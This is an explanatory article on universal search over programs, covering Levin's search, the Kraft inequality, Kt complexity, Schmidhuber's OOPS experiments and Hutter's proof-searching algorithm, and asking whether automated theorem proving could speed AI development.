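# Universal search over programs, and whether automated theorem proving could speed up AI development by finding better algorithms

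## Programs, running time and proof

Universal search is a family of methods in computer science for finding a fast algorithm by searching the space of all possible programs. Each method is guaranteed to solve a problem nearly as fast as the best program for it, up to an overhead with a known formula. Leonid Levin published the earliest version in 1973. It runs every program and checks the answers. In 2002 Marcus Hutter added an algorithm that searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. Neither method requires knowing beforehand how to solve the problem, but both are far too slow to use as they stand. The AI systems that found new algorithms in 2025 and 2026 also search among programs, but they rely on learned guesses about where to look and lack the guarantee.

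### Programs as strings of bits

A computer stores a program as a string of bits (zeros and ones). Theorists imagine such strings running on a universal machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can simulate every other computer. The length of a program p, written l(p), is the number of bits in it, so 010 has length 3.

A program's length depends on the programming language, but less than one might expect. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that every general-purpose language can express a translator for every other. Putting a Java translator written in LISP in front of a Java program, for example, gives a LISP program for the same task. The shortest LISP program for a task is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every task.

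In universal search, a program's length determines how much computing time it gets. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts with just two algorithms, A and B, where nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed and stopping at the first answer takes twice as long as running the faster one alone. Infinitely many programs can't share the time equally, because each share would be zero. Universal search therefore gives each program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the available time, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A three-bit program gets 1/8 of the time, and a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024.

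These fractions must not add up to more than 1, and if every string of bits counts as a program, they do. The strings 0 and 1 already use up the whole of the time between them, the four strings of two bits would use it up again, and so on for each length. Theorists avoid this by admitting only a prefix-free set of programs, one in which no program is the beginning of another. A small example, from the lecture slides of Roos (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, has four members:

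| Program | Length in bits | Share of time | Minutes in each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 15 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 7.5 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7.5 |

The shares sum to exactly 1. No fifth program can be added, because any other string either begins with one of these four or is the beginning of one. A program with code 110 gets one eighth of the machine's time, so it takes eight minutes to do what it could do in one minute with the machine to itself.

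That the shares of a prefix-free set never exceed 1 in total is the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−l(p)) ≤ 1

Roos proves the inequality by imagining a series of coin tosses, recorded as 0 for heads and 1 for tails, that stops as soon as it spells out a program. The chance of stopping at a particular program p is 2^(−l(p)), because each of its l(p) bits has a 1/2 chance of matching the toss. No program is the beginning of another, so each series can stop at only one program. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The argument also holds for infinitely many programs. MacKay (2003), in *Symbol Codes*, compares the inequality to shopping in a supermarket with a budget of 1, where a codeword of length l costs 2^(−l), so shorter codewords cost more.

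Making programs prefix-free lengthens them only slightly. One way is to put a description of the program's length in front of it, which adds about 21 bits to a program of 1,000 bits. But each additional bit halves a program's share of the search time and so doubles the wait for its answer.

### Running time and overhead

The running time of a program is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the size n of its input. For example, the multiplication method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover the Perfect Way to Multiply*, this takes 9 single-digit multiplications for two three-digit numbers and 10,000 for two 100-digit numbers. For two numbers of a billion digits each, it takes 10¹⁸, or about 30 years on a modern computer.

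In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar that no general method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than n² steps. Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, who was in the audience, found one that needs about n^1.58. Later methods reduced this further, and *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, reached the bound that two other researchers had conjectured in 1971. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs very slightly fewer steps.

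The O() in that title gives an upper bound on how fast a quantity grows. A program runs in time O(n²) if there is a constant c such that it takes at most c·n² steps on inputs of size n, for every sufficiently large n. The notation leaves out the size of c, any terms that grow more slowly than n², and behaviour on small inputs. So 3n² and 10¹²·n² + 5n are both O(n²), though the second is more than 300 billion times the first. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids the notation where possible for this reason, and points out that even 10⁴² is O(1).

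The omitted quantities largely determine the running time of universal search, and they are of two kinds. Multiplicative overhead multiplies the running time of the best program. At a factor of 1,000, a one-second job takes 17 minutes and a one-day job takes nearly three years. Additive overhead adds a fixed amount of time, whatever the size of the input. If it adds 1,000 seconds, the one-second job again takes 17 minutes, but the one-day job takes a day and 17 minutes. Additive overhead therefore becomes negligible on large enough inputs, though they may have to be very large. Hutter concedes in his 2007 guide that removing the multiplicative constant from universal search introduces an even larger additive constant.

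A program's O() figure may have little to do with its speed in practice. In a made-up example, program A takes n² steps and program B takes 10¹²·n steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Input size n | Time for A, with n² steps | Time for B, with 10¹²·n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 12 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 32,000 years |
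| 1 trillion | 32 million years | 32 million years |

B is asymptotically faster, since O(n) grows more slowly than O(n²). But it is faster only on inputs of more than a trillion items, and at that size both programs take at least 32 million years.

Computer scientists call a program like B a galactic algorithm, meaning that it is faster than its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Lipton (2010) introduced the term in *Galactic Algorithms* and credits Ken Regan with the name. One of Lipton's examples is a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts n items in order. Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi designed this network to need only O(n log n) comparisons. Donald Knuth judged an older, asymptotically worse network to be much better unless n exceeds the memory of all the computers on Earth.

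Lipton does not mean the word as an insult, because a galactic algorithm may contain a technique that someone reuses in a practical one, may refute a belief about how hard a problem is, or may become practical when hardware changes. It is also not always clear which algorithms deserve the label. Lipton applied it to Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). Michael Mitzenmacher objected that students who programmed it every year on their laptops found it faster than the standard method once the matrices had a few dozen rows. Other readers replied that the students were comparing it with a slow version of the standard method, which could be made about ten times faster with an afternoon of tuning. Both sides had a point, since whether an algorithm is galactic depends on the algorithm it is compared with and the machine that runs it. Strassen's method has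 since found practical use.

### Answers that are easy to check

Levin's search applies to inversion problems, which Levin describes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem* as finding inputs that could produce a given result in a given process. Given a function f that a computer can evaluate quickly and a value y, the task is to find some x with f(x) = y.

Factoring is the standard example. Let f multiply two whole numbers greater than 1. Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051 in one step. Someone who starts with 8,051 and divides it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) finds 83 at the twenty-third division. With two primes of 300 digits each, school multiplication takes 90,000 small products, which a computer does in a fraction of a millisecond, while trying the primes in order would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Cleverer methods shorten that search a great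 deal, but checking an answer by multiplying still takes far less work than trial division.

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Here it multiplies the proposed factors and compares the product with the original number. The verifier allows the search to use programs that nobody understands or trusts. Most strings of bits are programs that print nonsense or never halt, and the verifier rejects the nonsense regardless of which program printed it. Levin counts the check as part of the running time, so a slow verifier slows the search.

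A verifier confirms only one answer to one input, so the same program could still be wrong on the next. Some answers also have no obvious quick check. If a route planner returns a 4,100-kilometre tour of twenty cities, adding up the distances confirms the length but does not show that no shorter tour exists. Establishing that a program is right on every input requires a proof.

### Finding a proof and checking one

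A formal proof is stricter than the prose proofs mathematicians usually write for one another. It is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of inference, such as the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A computer can check the proof mechanically by looking for each line in the list of axioms and, if it isn't there, searching the earlier lines for a pair from which it follows. According to Hutter's 2002 paper, checking a proof of l bits takes O(l²) steps.

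Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. There are nearly 2^(l+1) strings of at most l bits, and a blind search may have to try most of them. For a proof of 1,000 bits, checking takes about a million steps, ignoring the constant factor, but there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates to search. So the search for a proof of a given statement is itself an inversion problem, with the proof checker as its verifier.

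Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician writes a proof as code, and the computer verifies every step. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, explains in the magazine *Asterisk* that a calculator can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 but, unlike Lean, cannot check a proof that the square root of two is irrational. Older tools of this kind include Coq, under development since 1984, and Isabelle, which dates from 1986. Engineers also use these tools to verify software. Amazon Web Services, for example, uses Lean to prove that the access rules of its Cedar permissions system have certain security properties.

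A checked proof establishes only the exact statement given to the checker. Marblestone notes that when an AI model translates mathematics from English into Lean, the result can be a valid proof of something other than what its users meant. Likewise, a valid proof that a program meets its specification is useless if the specification describes the wrong function.

Proof checkers such as Lean must be given a proof. Automated theorem proving is the attempt to have a computer find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes a program that starts from a set of assumptions and a desired conclusion, then applies rules of deduction until it finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of resources. The rules must be sound, meaning that they derive only true conclusions from true assumptions.

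A prover need not combine formulas in every permitted way. In a small example from the encyclopedia, the assumptions are that everything is P or Q, that every P is R, and that every Q is R, and the task is to prove that something is R. A prover that tries every permitted combination reaches the result in 21 lines, while one that always builds on its latest line needs 8. Research problems call for thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, so trying everything is impractical. Even so, a prover named EQP completed the answer to a question about Robbins algebras, a kind of algebraic system, that Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to answer.

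All of this is deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the assumptions are. Induction infers from past cases what is likely to hold in a new one, and it can fail after a long run of successes. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Forty primes in a row would convince most people that the pattern continues, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Algebra would have predicted this, since n² + n equals n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 41 when n = 40, and adding 41 gives another multiple of 41. Testing a program on sample inputs is also induction, whereas a proof covers every input.

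A search still needs induction to decide what to try next. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length, formalized induction with the rule that, among explanations that fit the data, likelihood falls exponentially with the length of the shortest description. This is the weight 2^(−l(p)) again, now used as a probability instead of a share of time. Experience can supply better weights than length alone. In proof search, a bad guess wastes time but does not affect correctness, since the checker rejects any step that does not follow.

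### The loop between algorithms and AI

Faster algorithms for the operations that take up most of the computing time in training and running AI models could make AI cheaper to develop, or let a laboratory run more experiments on the same machines. Better AI could then find more such algorithms, either by proving that a program is correct and fast or by writing and testing many programs, and these algorithms could reduce the cost of development further. How much can automated theorem proving, or any other search through the space of programs, contribute to this loop?

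## Levin's universal search, which runs every program and checks the answers

### From Kolmogorov's seminar to a two-page paper

Universal search grew out of a Soviet dispute over exhaustive search, the method of trying every possibility in turn. In the 1950s Sergey Yablonsky wrote a paper that he believed proved one problem has no substantially better method. Levin recalls in a 2021 talk that Kolmogorov thought the claim baseless because the proof considered only one type of algorithm. Karatsuba soon found a fast way to multiply, which Levin took as evidence that common sense is an unreliable guide to how hard a problem is.

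Kolmogorov had also defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. Levin saw that a similar construction yields a search algorithm that no other can beat by more than a constant factor. Kolmogorov found this too abstract. He was more interested in Levin's remark that every search problem translates into a single puzzle about fitting tiles together, and thought Levin should publish that. Levin wanted to wait until he found a translation into a problem that mathematicians already cared about, and spent years trying without success. Then he ran into trouble with the communist authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could.

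The journal received Levin's two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) in June 1972. The abstract mentions only the translation of search problems into one another, which began the theory of NP-completeness that Stephen Cook and Richard Karp developed independently in the West. Kolmogorov had agreed to let Levin include the optimal search too, but the paper states only that such an algorithm exists. *The New AI*, a later survey, therefore says that the method now known as Levin search "may be" the one he meant. Levin described a version of it in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) and credited related ideas to Leonard Adleman.

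### The algorithm and its bound

Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* describes the algorithm in phases. In phase i, the computer takes every program p of at most i bits and runs it from the beginning for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. The verifier checks each output, and the search stops at the first correct answer. If no program succeeds, phase i + 1 begins, which gives each earlier program twice as many steps and each program of i + 1 bits one step. A program stuck in an infinite loop can't block the search, because every run has a step limit.

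With only the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the first six phases allot these numbers of steps:

| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

Suppose that only program 110 solves the problem, and that it needs five steps, including the check. The search cuts it off after four steps in phase 5, but it succeeds in phase 6. By then the search has spent 60 steps on the earlier phases, 48 on programs 0 and 10 in phase 6, and 5 on 110 itself, for a total of 113.

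The general bound follows from the Kraft inequality. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, since the sum of 2^(i − l(p)) over all programs is 2^i times a sum that cannot exceed 1. A program that needs t(p) steps, including verification, finishes in the first phase that gives it at least that many. Its allowance only doubles from one phase to the next, so at that point 2^i is less than 2 · 2^(l(p)) · t(p). All the phases so far take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than twice 2^i. Therefore

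total steps < 4 · 2^(l(p)) · t(p)

For program 110 the bound is 4 · 8 · 5 = 160 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent switching between programs, which adds another constant factor. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest product of 2^(l(p)) and t(p) determines the search time. A 20-bit program that needs a million steps will finish long before a 60-bit program that needs a thousand.

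For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the product 2²⁰ × 1,000 is about 10⁹, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second would find the answer within a few seconds. For a 100-bit program, the length of 12 or 13 typed characters, with the same running time, the product is about 10³³, and the search would take the same computer about three million times the age of the universe.

The bound is appealing in theory because the factor 2^(l(p)) does not depend on the input. If some undiscovered program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, then Levin's search also factors them in O(n³) steps.

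### Length and time on one scale

Since an extra bit of program length costs as much as a doubling of running time, Levin's complexity Kt combines the two. For the inversion problem f(w) = x, with w unknown,

Kt(w | x) = the minimum of l(p) + log₂ t(p)

over all programs p that produce w when given x, where t(p) includes the time to compute f(w) and compare it with x. The 20-bit program above has a value of about 30, and 2³⁰ is about 10⁹. Kolmogorov's measure, which counts only length, is uncomputable, because a short program that has been running for years might still print w tomorrow. Adding the logarithm of time removes that difficulty.

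Levin's search generates and checks candidate answers in order of increasing Kt, and by his description it reaches all those of complexity up to k in about 2ᵏ steps. Applied to mathematics, x is a theorem, w is a proof and f is the proof checker. This order is very different from order of length. Suppose a theorem has two proofs. One has 1,000 bits and no pattern that would let a shorter program print it. The other has a million bits but repeats one routine over many cases, so a 60-bit program can write and check it in a trillion steps. A search by length may have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to find the short proof. The long proof has a Kt of about 100, so a search in order of Kt finds it first, although 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far too many.

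Kt also measures how hard it is to find a proof of a single theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Complexity theory normally measures how the resources needed to solve a whole family of problems grow with input size, which doesn't measure the difficulty of any one statement.

### What the search would do if P = NP

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program answers in polynomial time, meaning at most n^c steps for an input of length n and some fixed c. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a supporting answer that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a number has a factor below some limit is in NP, since a program can check a proposed factor by division. Nobody knows whether P and NP are equal.

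If P = NP, some program finds the answers to all problems whose answers can be checked in polynomial time, and it does so in polynomial time whenever answers exist. Levin's search runs that program along with all the others, so it finds the answers in polynomial time too. We therefore already know an algorithm that would work in this case, even if mathematicians proved P = NP by an indirect argument that gave no hint of what the program looked like.

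Levin's search would probably be useless in practice. If the shortest polynomial-time program for a problem has 1,000 bits, the search multiplies that program's running time by about 10³⁰¹. This makes it a galactic algorithm, one that scales well in theory but is too slow to use. The search also can't show that a problem has no solution, because in that case it runs forever. If P and NP differ, the optimality result still holds, but even the fastest program for the hardest problems in NP is slow.

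### Experiments with small programs

In work from 1995 to 1997, Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the search beyond well-specified inversion problems. *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a search for simple neural networks that fit a few examples, in the hope that simple networks would also be right on new data. The network multiplied each of 100 input bits by a weight and summed the results. One task was to count the ones in the input, which requires every weight to be 1. Another was to add up the positions of the ones, which requires each weight to equal its position. The training data consisted of three examples.

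Three examples give three equations for 100 unknown weights, so a huge number of networks fit them, and nothing in ordinary training favors the right one. Schmidhuber instead searched for programs that print the weights. A program that prints the number 1 over and over is shorter than one that prints 100 unrelated numbers, so the search tries it early.

Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated both experiments with the original 13 instructions. For the counting task, they found the program 1, 0, 2, 0. Instruction 1 outputs the contents of a memory address, here address 0, and instruction 2 jumps back to the start. Address 0 holds the program's own first number, which is 1, so the program fills the network with ones. For the positions task, they found an eight-number program that adds 1 to a memory cell, outputs it and repeats.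 Both solutions were right on all other inputs.

In 2026 the GitHub group cybertronai published its own versions. In *levin-count-inputs*, the programs read the input bits and count them directly, without a network. They use eight instructions of three bits each, including a ready-made loop over the input. The search found a 15-bit program that was right on all 200 new inputs. The program needs 402 steps, so it failed in phase 23, which allowed it 256, and succeeded in phase 24, which allowed it 512. The whole search took about one second and 5.8 million steps. That is fewer than the bound of 2¹⁵ × 402, or 13 million, because many programs crash or stop before their time is up.

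| Task | Version | Program runs | Length of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the ones | Piepenbrock and Brugman | 74 | 4 numbers |
| Count the ones | cybertronai | 770,603 | 5 instructions |
| Add the positions | Piepenbrock and Brugman | 34,341 | 8 numbers |
| Add the positions, with a different output instruction | Piepenbrock and Brugman | 227,417 | 9 numbers |
| Add the positions | cybertronai's *levin-add-positions* | 58 | 3 instructions |

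None of these experiments repeats Schmidhuber's exactly. He drew programs at random, with short ones more likely, while both later groups searched them systematically. Piepenbrock and Brugman gave programs ten cells of working memory instead of 1,000 and skipped obviously invalid programs, which both shrink the search. The developers at cybertronai, who worked partly from later accounts, put Schmidhuber's search for the counting program at between 100,000 and a million programs. Their positions task is much easier than the original. The computer runs each candidate once for every input bit and supplies the bit and its position, so a solution only has to multiply the two and add the result to a total. These programs cannot contain loops, so the time limits never matter and the experiment tests only the preference for short programs.

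The table shows most clearly how the choice of language affects the size of the search. Piepenbrock and Brugman changed two of the 13 instructions, which made the solution one number longer and the search almost seven times as large. Between the two groups, the size of the search for the same task differs by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so whoever designs the instructions can make the search much smaller before it starts.

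The experiments also had a verifier only in a loose sense, because it checked just the three training examples. The only reason to expect the program to work on other inputs was that it was short. That expectation was correct here, on tasks that have very short solutions. Schmidhuber called the tasks toy problems and wrote that much remained to be done before large applications would be feasible.

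### Learning from earlier searches

Levin's search starts from scratch on each problem. The weight 2^(−l(p)) can be replaced with any other probability P(p), which allows the search to use experience and changes the multiplicative overhead from 2^(l(p)) to 1/P(p). This probabilistic search tries programs in order of prior probability and running time and checks their output. Making the right program a thousand times more probable makes the search a thousand times faster.

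Adaptive Levin search makes the instructions in a successful program more probable in later searches. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, kept a table of the probability of each instruction at each place in a program. After a success, they raised the probability q of every instruction in the successful program to q + γ(1 − q), where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and multiplied the probabilities of the alternatives by 1 − γ. With nine equally likely instructions and γ = 0.32, one success raises the probability of each instruction used from 0.11 to 0.40, which makes a program of four such instructions about 160 times more probable.

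They first tested plain Levin search in a maze with 952 free squares, where a simulated agent could sense only whether the way was clear ahead, to its left and to its right. After 97 million steps, the search found a shortest path to the goal. Its program amounted to repeating the same moves six times, going forward to the fifth opening on the left and then turning left. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, had not succeeded after a billion steps with similarly limited information. Given the agent's exact position, it needed only about 695,000 steps, roughly 1/140 as many as Levin search. So searching for programs was useful when the solution was simple but the agent could sense little of its surroundings.

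The adaptive version then had to find seven goals in a smaller maze, from the easiest to the hardest. Plain Levin search took 27.8 million steps and adaptive search took 650,000. On an easier set of four goals, adaptation slowed the search from 8,700 steps to 12,900. In the seven-goal task, the adapted probabilities fitted the solution for the fifth goal so closely that they delayed the search for the sixth. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore added a procedure that undoes changes to the probabilities if faster progress does not follow. This cut the 650,000 steps to 405,000 and made the choice of learning rate less critical. Without the procedure, many learning rates failed.

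*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes OOPS, a system that permanently stores each successful program. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent success and the other half on programs that start from scratch. Any program may call a stored one, or copy and edit it. A program may also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so the search can find a better way of searching. Schmidhuber calculated that OOPS takes at most eight times as long as an ideal search with the same probabilities, ignoring hardware overhead. The factor of eight is the product of three factors of two, which come from dividing the time in half, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and resetting the computer's memory after failed programs.

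The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. In a week on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, producing n ones followed by n twos, for every n up to 30. OOPS found a recursive program, one that calls itself, for this task in about a third of a day. After about three more days, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the Hanoi puzzle for every number of disks up to 30.

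The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which makes another recursive program easier to find. Schmidhuber estimated that this sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, and that the search would otherwise have taken several years. The speed-up also depended on Schmidhuber, who chose the training task because it would teach recursion and raised the probabilities of the instructions specific to each puzzle in advance. He notes that OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and that working through a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than going straight to the final problem. OOPS tested its program only up to 30 disks, and Schmidhuber concluded from reading the code that it solves the puzzle for any number.

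### Whether the constant has to be huge

The main objection to Levin's search is the factor 2^(l(p)). Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that the fastest program for a realistic problem is unlikely to fit into fewer than 50 bits of a general-purpose language, and 2^50 is about 10^15. Schmidhuber quotes Levin himself as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite".

A specialised language reduces the factor. Schaul and Schmidhuber used one containing only two existing programs for satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One program was fast but never stopped if the formula had no solution, while the other was slower but always stopped. The slow program got a third of the time, and the fast one got the rest, divided among runs with different random choices. On 100 formulas, the combination never took more than three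 times as long as the better of the two programs. But a search with this language is not universal, because it can find only those two programs. Schaul and Schmidhuber regard this trade-off as unavoidable, because a more general language means a larger factor.

Levin disputes that the constant factors must be enormous. He said in 2021 that people are tempted to assume the worst because his theorem ignores these factors completely. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Evolution could not have trained them for that, so he concludes that they must contain some quite efficient and quite universal method of guessing. Every bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time, so a fast universal search needs an extremely economical language. Levin suspects that the brain has one, though he describes this as just a feeling.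 He cites as a hint how well people agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome.

Human success shows that some physical system can solve new problems without an astronomical search, but it is weaker evidence that a machine starting with a bare instruction set can do so. Mathematicians study for years and build on one another's work, so the remaining step in a new problem may be short in the "language" they have acquired. Levin grants that the achievements are collective, but replies that computers can search through all the published papers too. The improvement OOPS made after its training task is consistent with either view, since experience had made its language better suited to the Hanoi puzzle. The AI systems of the 2020s acquire this kind of bias on a much larger scale by training language models on human text and code.

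*The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (Silva, 2026) proves a limit on how much built-in knowledge can shorten a search. It covers searches for a program that generates a given sequence, where the only feedback on a candidate is a score for how much of the sequence it reproduces. Each bit of built-in knowledge can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. Without such knowledge, the worst case comes close to 2^K candidates, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. The result requires, among other things, that only one program generates the sequence and that nearly correct programs get no partial credit. When partial credit helps guide the search towards the solution, it can take far fewer tries.

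Silva's example shows a way around the limit. A sequence hides a binary number of k digits, and every wrong guess scores zero, so a search by score needs about 2^(k−1) guesses on average. Anyone who looks at the first term of the sequence can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. Silva counts Levin's search among the methods that use only scores. In Levin's definition of Kt, however, the programs receive the problem x as input, so one of the candidates is a program that does this arithmetic, and its length stays the same as k grows. For large k, the search time therefore depends on how long it takes to find a good method of reading the problem, and brains may be efficient partly because they already have such methods.

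Levin has turned his doubt about the constants into a precise open question. He asks whether a problem to which all other inversion problems reduce has a "perfect" algorithm, one that no other algorithm beats by a factor of ten on any infinite set of inputs. An example of such a problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. No algorithm can beat Levin's search by more than a constant factor, but the size of that constant remains open. The definition of time must exclude tricks, such as making each step larger or omitting the final check.

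*An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* cites a theorem by Manuel Blum that some computing problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. If a perfect algorithm for three-colouring exists, a universal search need not have a huge constant, but knowing that the algorithm exists would not show how to find it.

### The cost of checking

Even if its constant factor were 1, Levin's search would take at least as long as the verifier. If the best program needs n steps and the verifier needs n², then for an input of size one million, the program takes a million steps and the check takes a trillion. Some checks take as long as the activity they assess. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot whose behaviour might take its entire lifetime to evaluate.

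Levin's search also starts over with each new input. Using it to factor a million numbers, when the 20-bit program that works is unknown and runs for 1,000 steps on each number, would take about 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 10⁹ for someone who already had the program. Keeping the program that worked last time, as OOPS does, avoids most of the repeated search, but the verifier still has to check every new answer. A proof that the program is correct would make those checks unnecessary. Hutter's algorithm searches for such proofs, but it has a large additive overhead.

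## Hutter's algorithm, which searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast

Marcus Hutter devised his algorithm in 2000 as a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* first described it, and the full paper appeared in 2002. Hutter's algorithm reduces Levin's multiplicative overhead to a factor of about five once the input is large enough, and it also works on problems whose answers nobody can check quickly. It is a deductive search because it looks for a formal proof about a program, whereas Levin's probabilistic search tests the program's output.

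### Three processes on one computer

The algorithm starts from a specification, p*, of the function the user wants to compute. This can be a slow program that already does the job, or a mathematical definition. A program p can replace p* if it gives the same output on every input. The algorithm also looks for a time bound, t, a second program that calculates an upper limit on the number of steps p will take. If p compares every item in a list of n items with every other, t might compute n².

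Three processes then run side by side. Process A gets 10% of the computer's time and goes through all formal proofs in order of length. It reads the last line of each valid proof to see whether it has the form

for every input y: p(y) = p*(y), and t(y) ≥ the number of steps p takes on y

for some program p and some bound t. If so, A adds the pair to a list. Nearly all proofs establish something else, and A ignores them.

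Process B, which also gets 10%, takes the pairs on the list and calculates each bound for the input x. Some bounds take a long time to calculate, so B works on all of them in parallel and gives each a share of its time proportional to 2^(−l(p) − l(t)), the same kind of weighting that Levin's search uses. Whenever B finds a bound lower than all previous ones, it records the corresponding program as the current best.

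Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs programs in bursts, the first lasting one step and each later one twice as long as the one before. At the start of each burst, it picks the current best program and runs it from the beginning. If the program finishes within the burst, C prints the output and stops all three processes. The output needs no checking, because A has already found a proof that the program is correct.

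C runs programs in bursts because A may find a better one at any moment. If C ran its first program to the end, it might take a century while A found another that takes a second. Switching at every improvement could repeatedly throw away nearly finished work. C therefore selects a program at the start of each burst and makes each burst twice as long as the last, so all the earlier bursts together take less time than the current one.

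In a made-up run, B computes during C's burst of 256 steps that program q needs at most 5,000 steps. During C's next burst, B computes that program r needs at most 1,500.

| Length of burst | Program | Outcome | Total steps by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, … 256 | p* | Out of time in every burst | 511 |
| 512 | q | Out of time | 1,023 |
| 1,024 | r | Out of time | 2,047 |
| 2,048 | r | Finishes after 1,500 steps | 3,547 |

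C gets 80% of the computer's time, so the whole run takes 3,547 / 0.8, or about 4,430 steps. That is three times as long as r would have taken alone.

### The bound and its constants

Hutter's theorem covers every program p that provably computes the same function as p* and has a proved time bound t_p. For each of them, the algorithm's running time on input x satisfies

time(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_(t_p)(x) + c_p

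Here time_(t_p)(x) is the time it takes to calculate the bound. The other two quantities depend on the program but not on the input:

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof) + 1) · O(l(proof)²)

The factor of 5 comes from C's bursts, which double in length. Suppose B has already calculated t_p(x). C will finish at the latest in the first burst longer than t_p(x), which is at most 2 · t_p(x) long. That burst and all the earlier ones add up to less than twice its length, so less than 4 · t_p(x). Dividing by C's 80% share of the computer gives 5 · t_p(x).

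The other terms account for the wait until A has found the proof and B has calculated the bound. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of at most l bits, and checking each takes O(l²) steps. A gets a tenth of the computing time, which multiplies the wait by 10. B also gets a tenth, and spends a fraction 2^(−l(p) − l(t_p)) of its share on calculating t_p. When the result arrives, C may be in the middle of a long burst with another program, which can multiply the total time by up to 4. Multiplying 10 by 4 gives the 40 in both constants.

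Giving C a larger share of the computer's time brings the factor of 5 closer to 4. With 98% for C and 1% each for A and B, the factor falls to about 4.1, but c_p and d_p grow tenfold. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter told him in 2002 about a way to bring the factor as close to 1 as desired.

Most bounds are quick to calculate, so the middle term is small compared with 5 · t_p(x) when the input is large enough, but the input may have to be extremely large. For a 50-bit program with a 20-bit bound of n² steps, d_p is about 5 × 10²². When n is 1 million, calculating n² takes roughly 400 steps, so the middle term is about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, compared with 10¹² for the program itself. 5 · t_p(x) overtakes the middle term only when n reaches about four trillion.

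The constant c_p is worse. The table sets the hidden constant in O(l²) to 1 and assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of proof | c_p in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 2 × 10²⁰ | 7,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 1,000 bits | 10³⁰⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹² years |

Useful proofs have to be much longer than 100 bits, because the last line alone contains p, t_p and p*.

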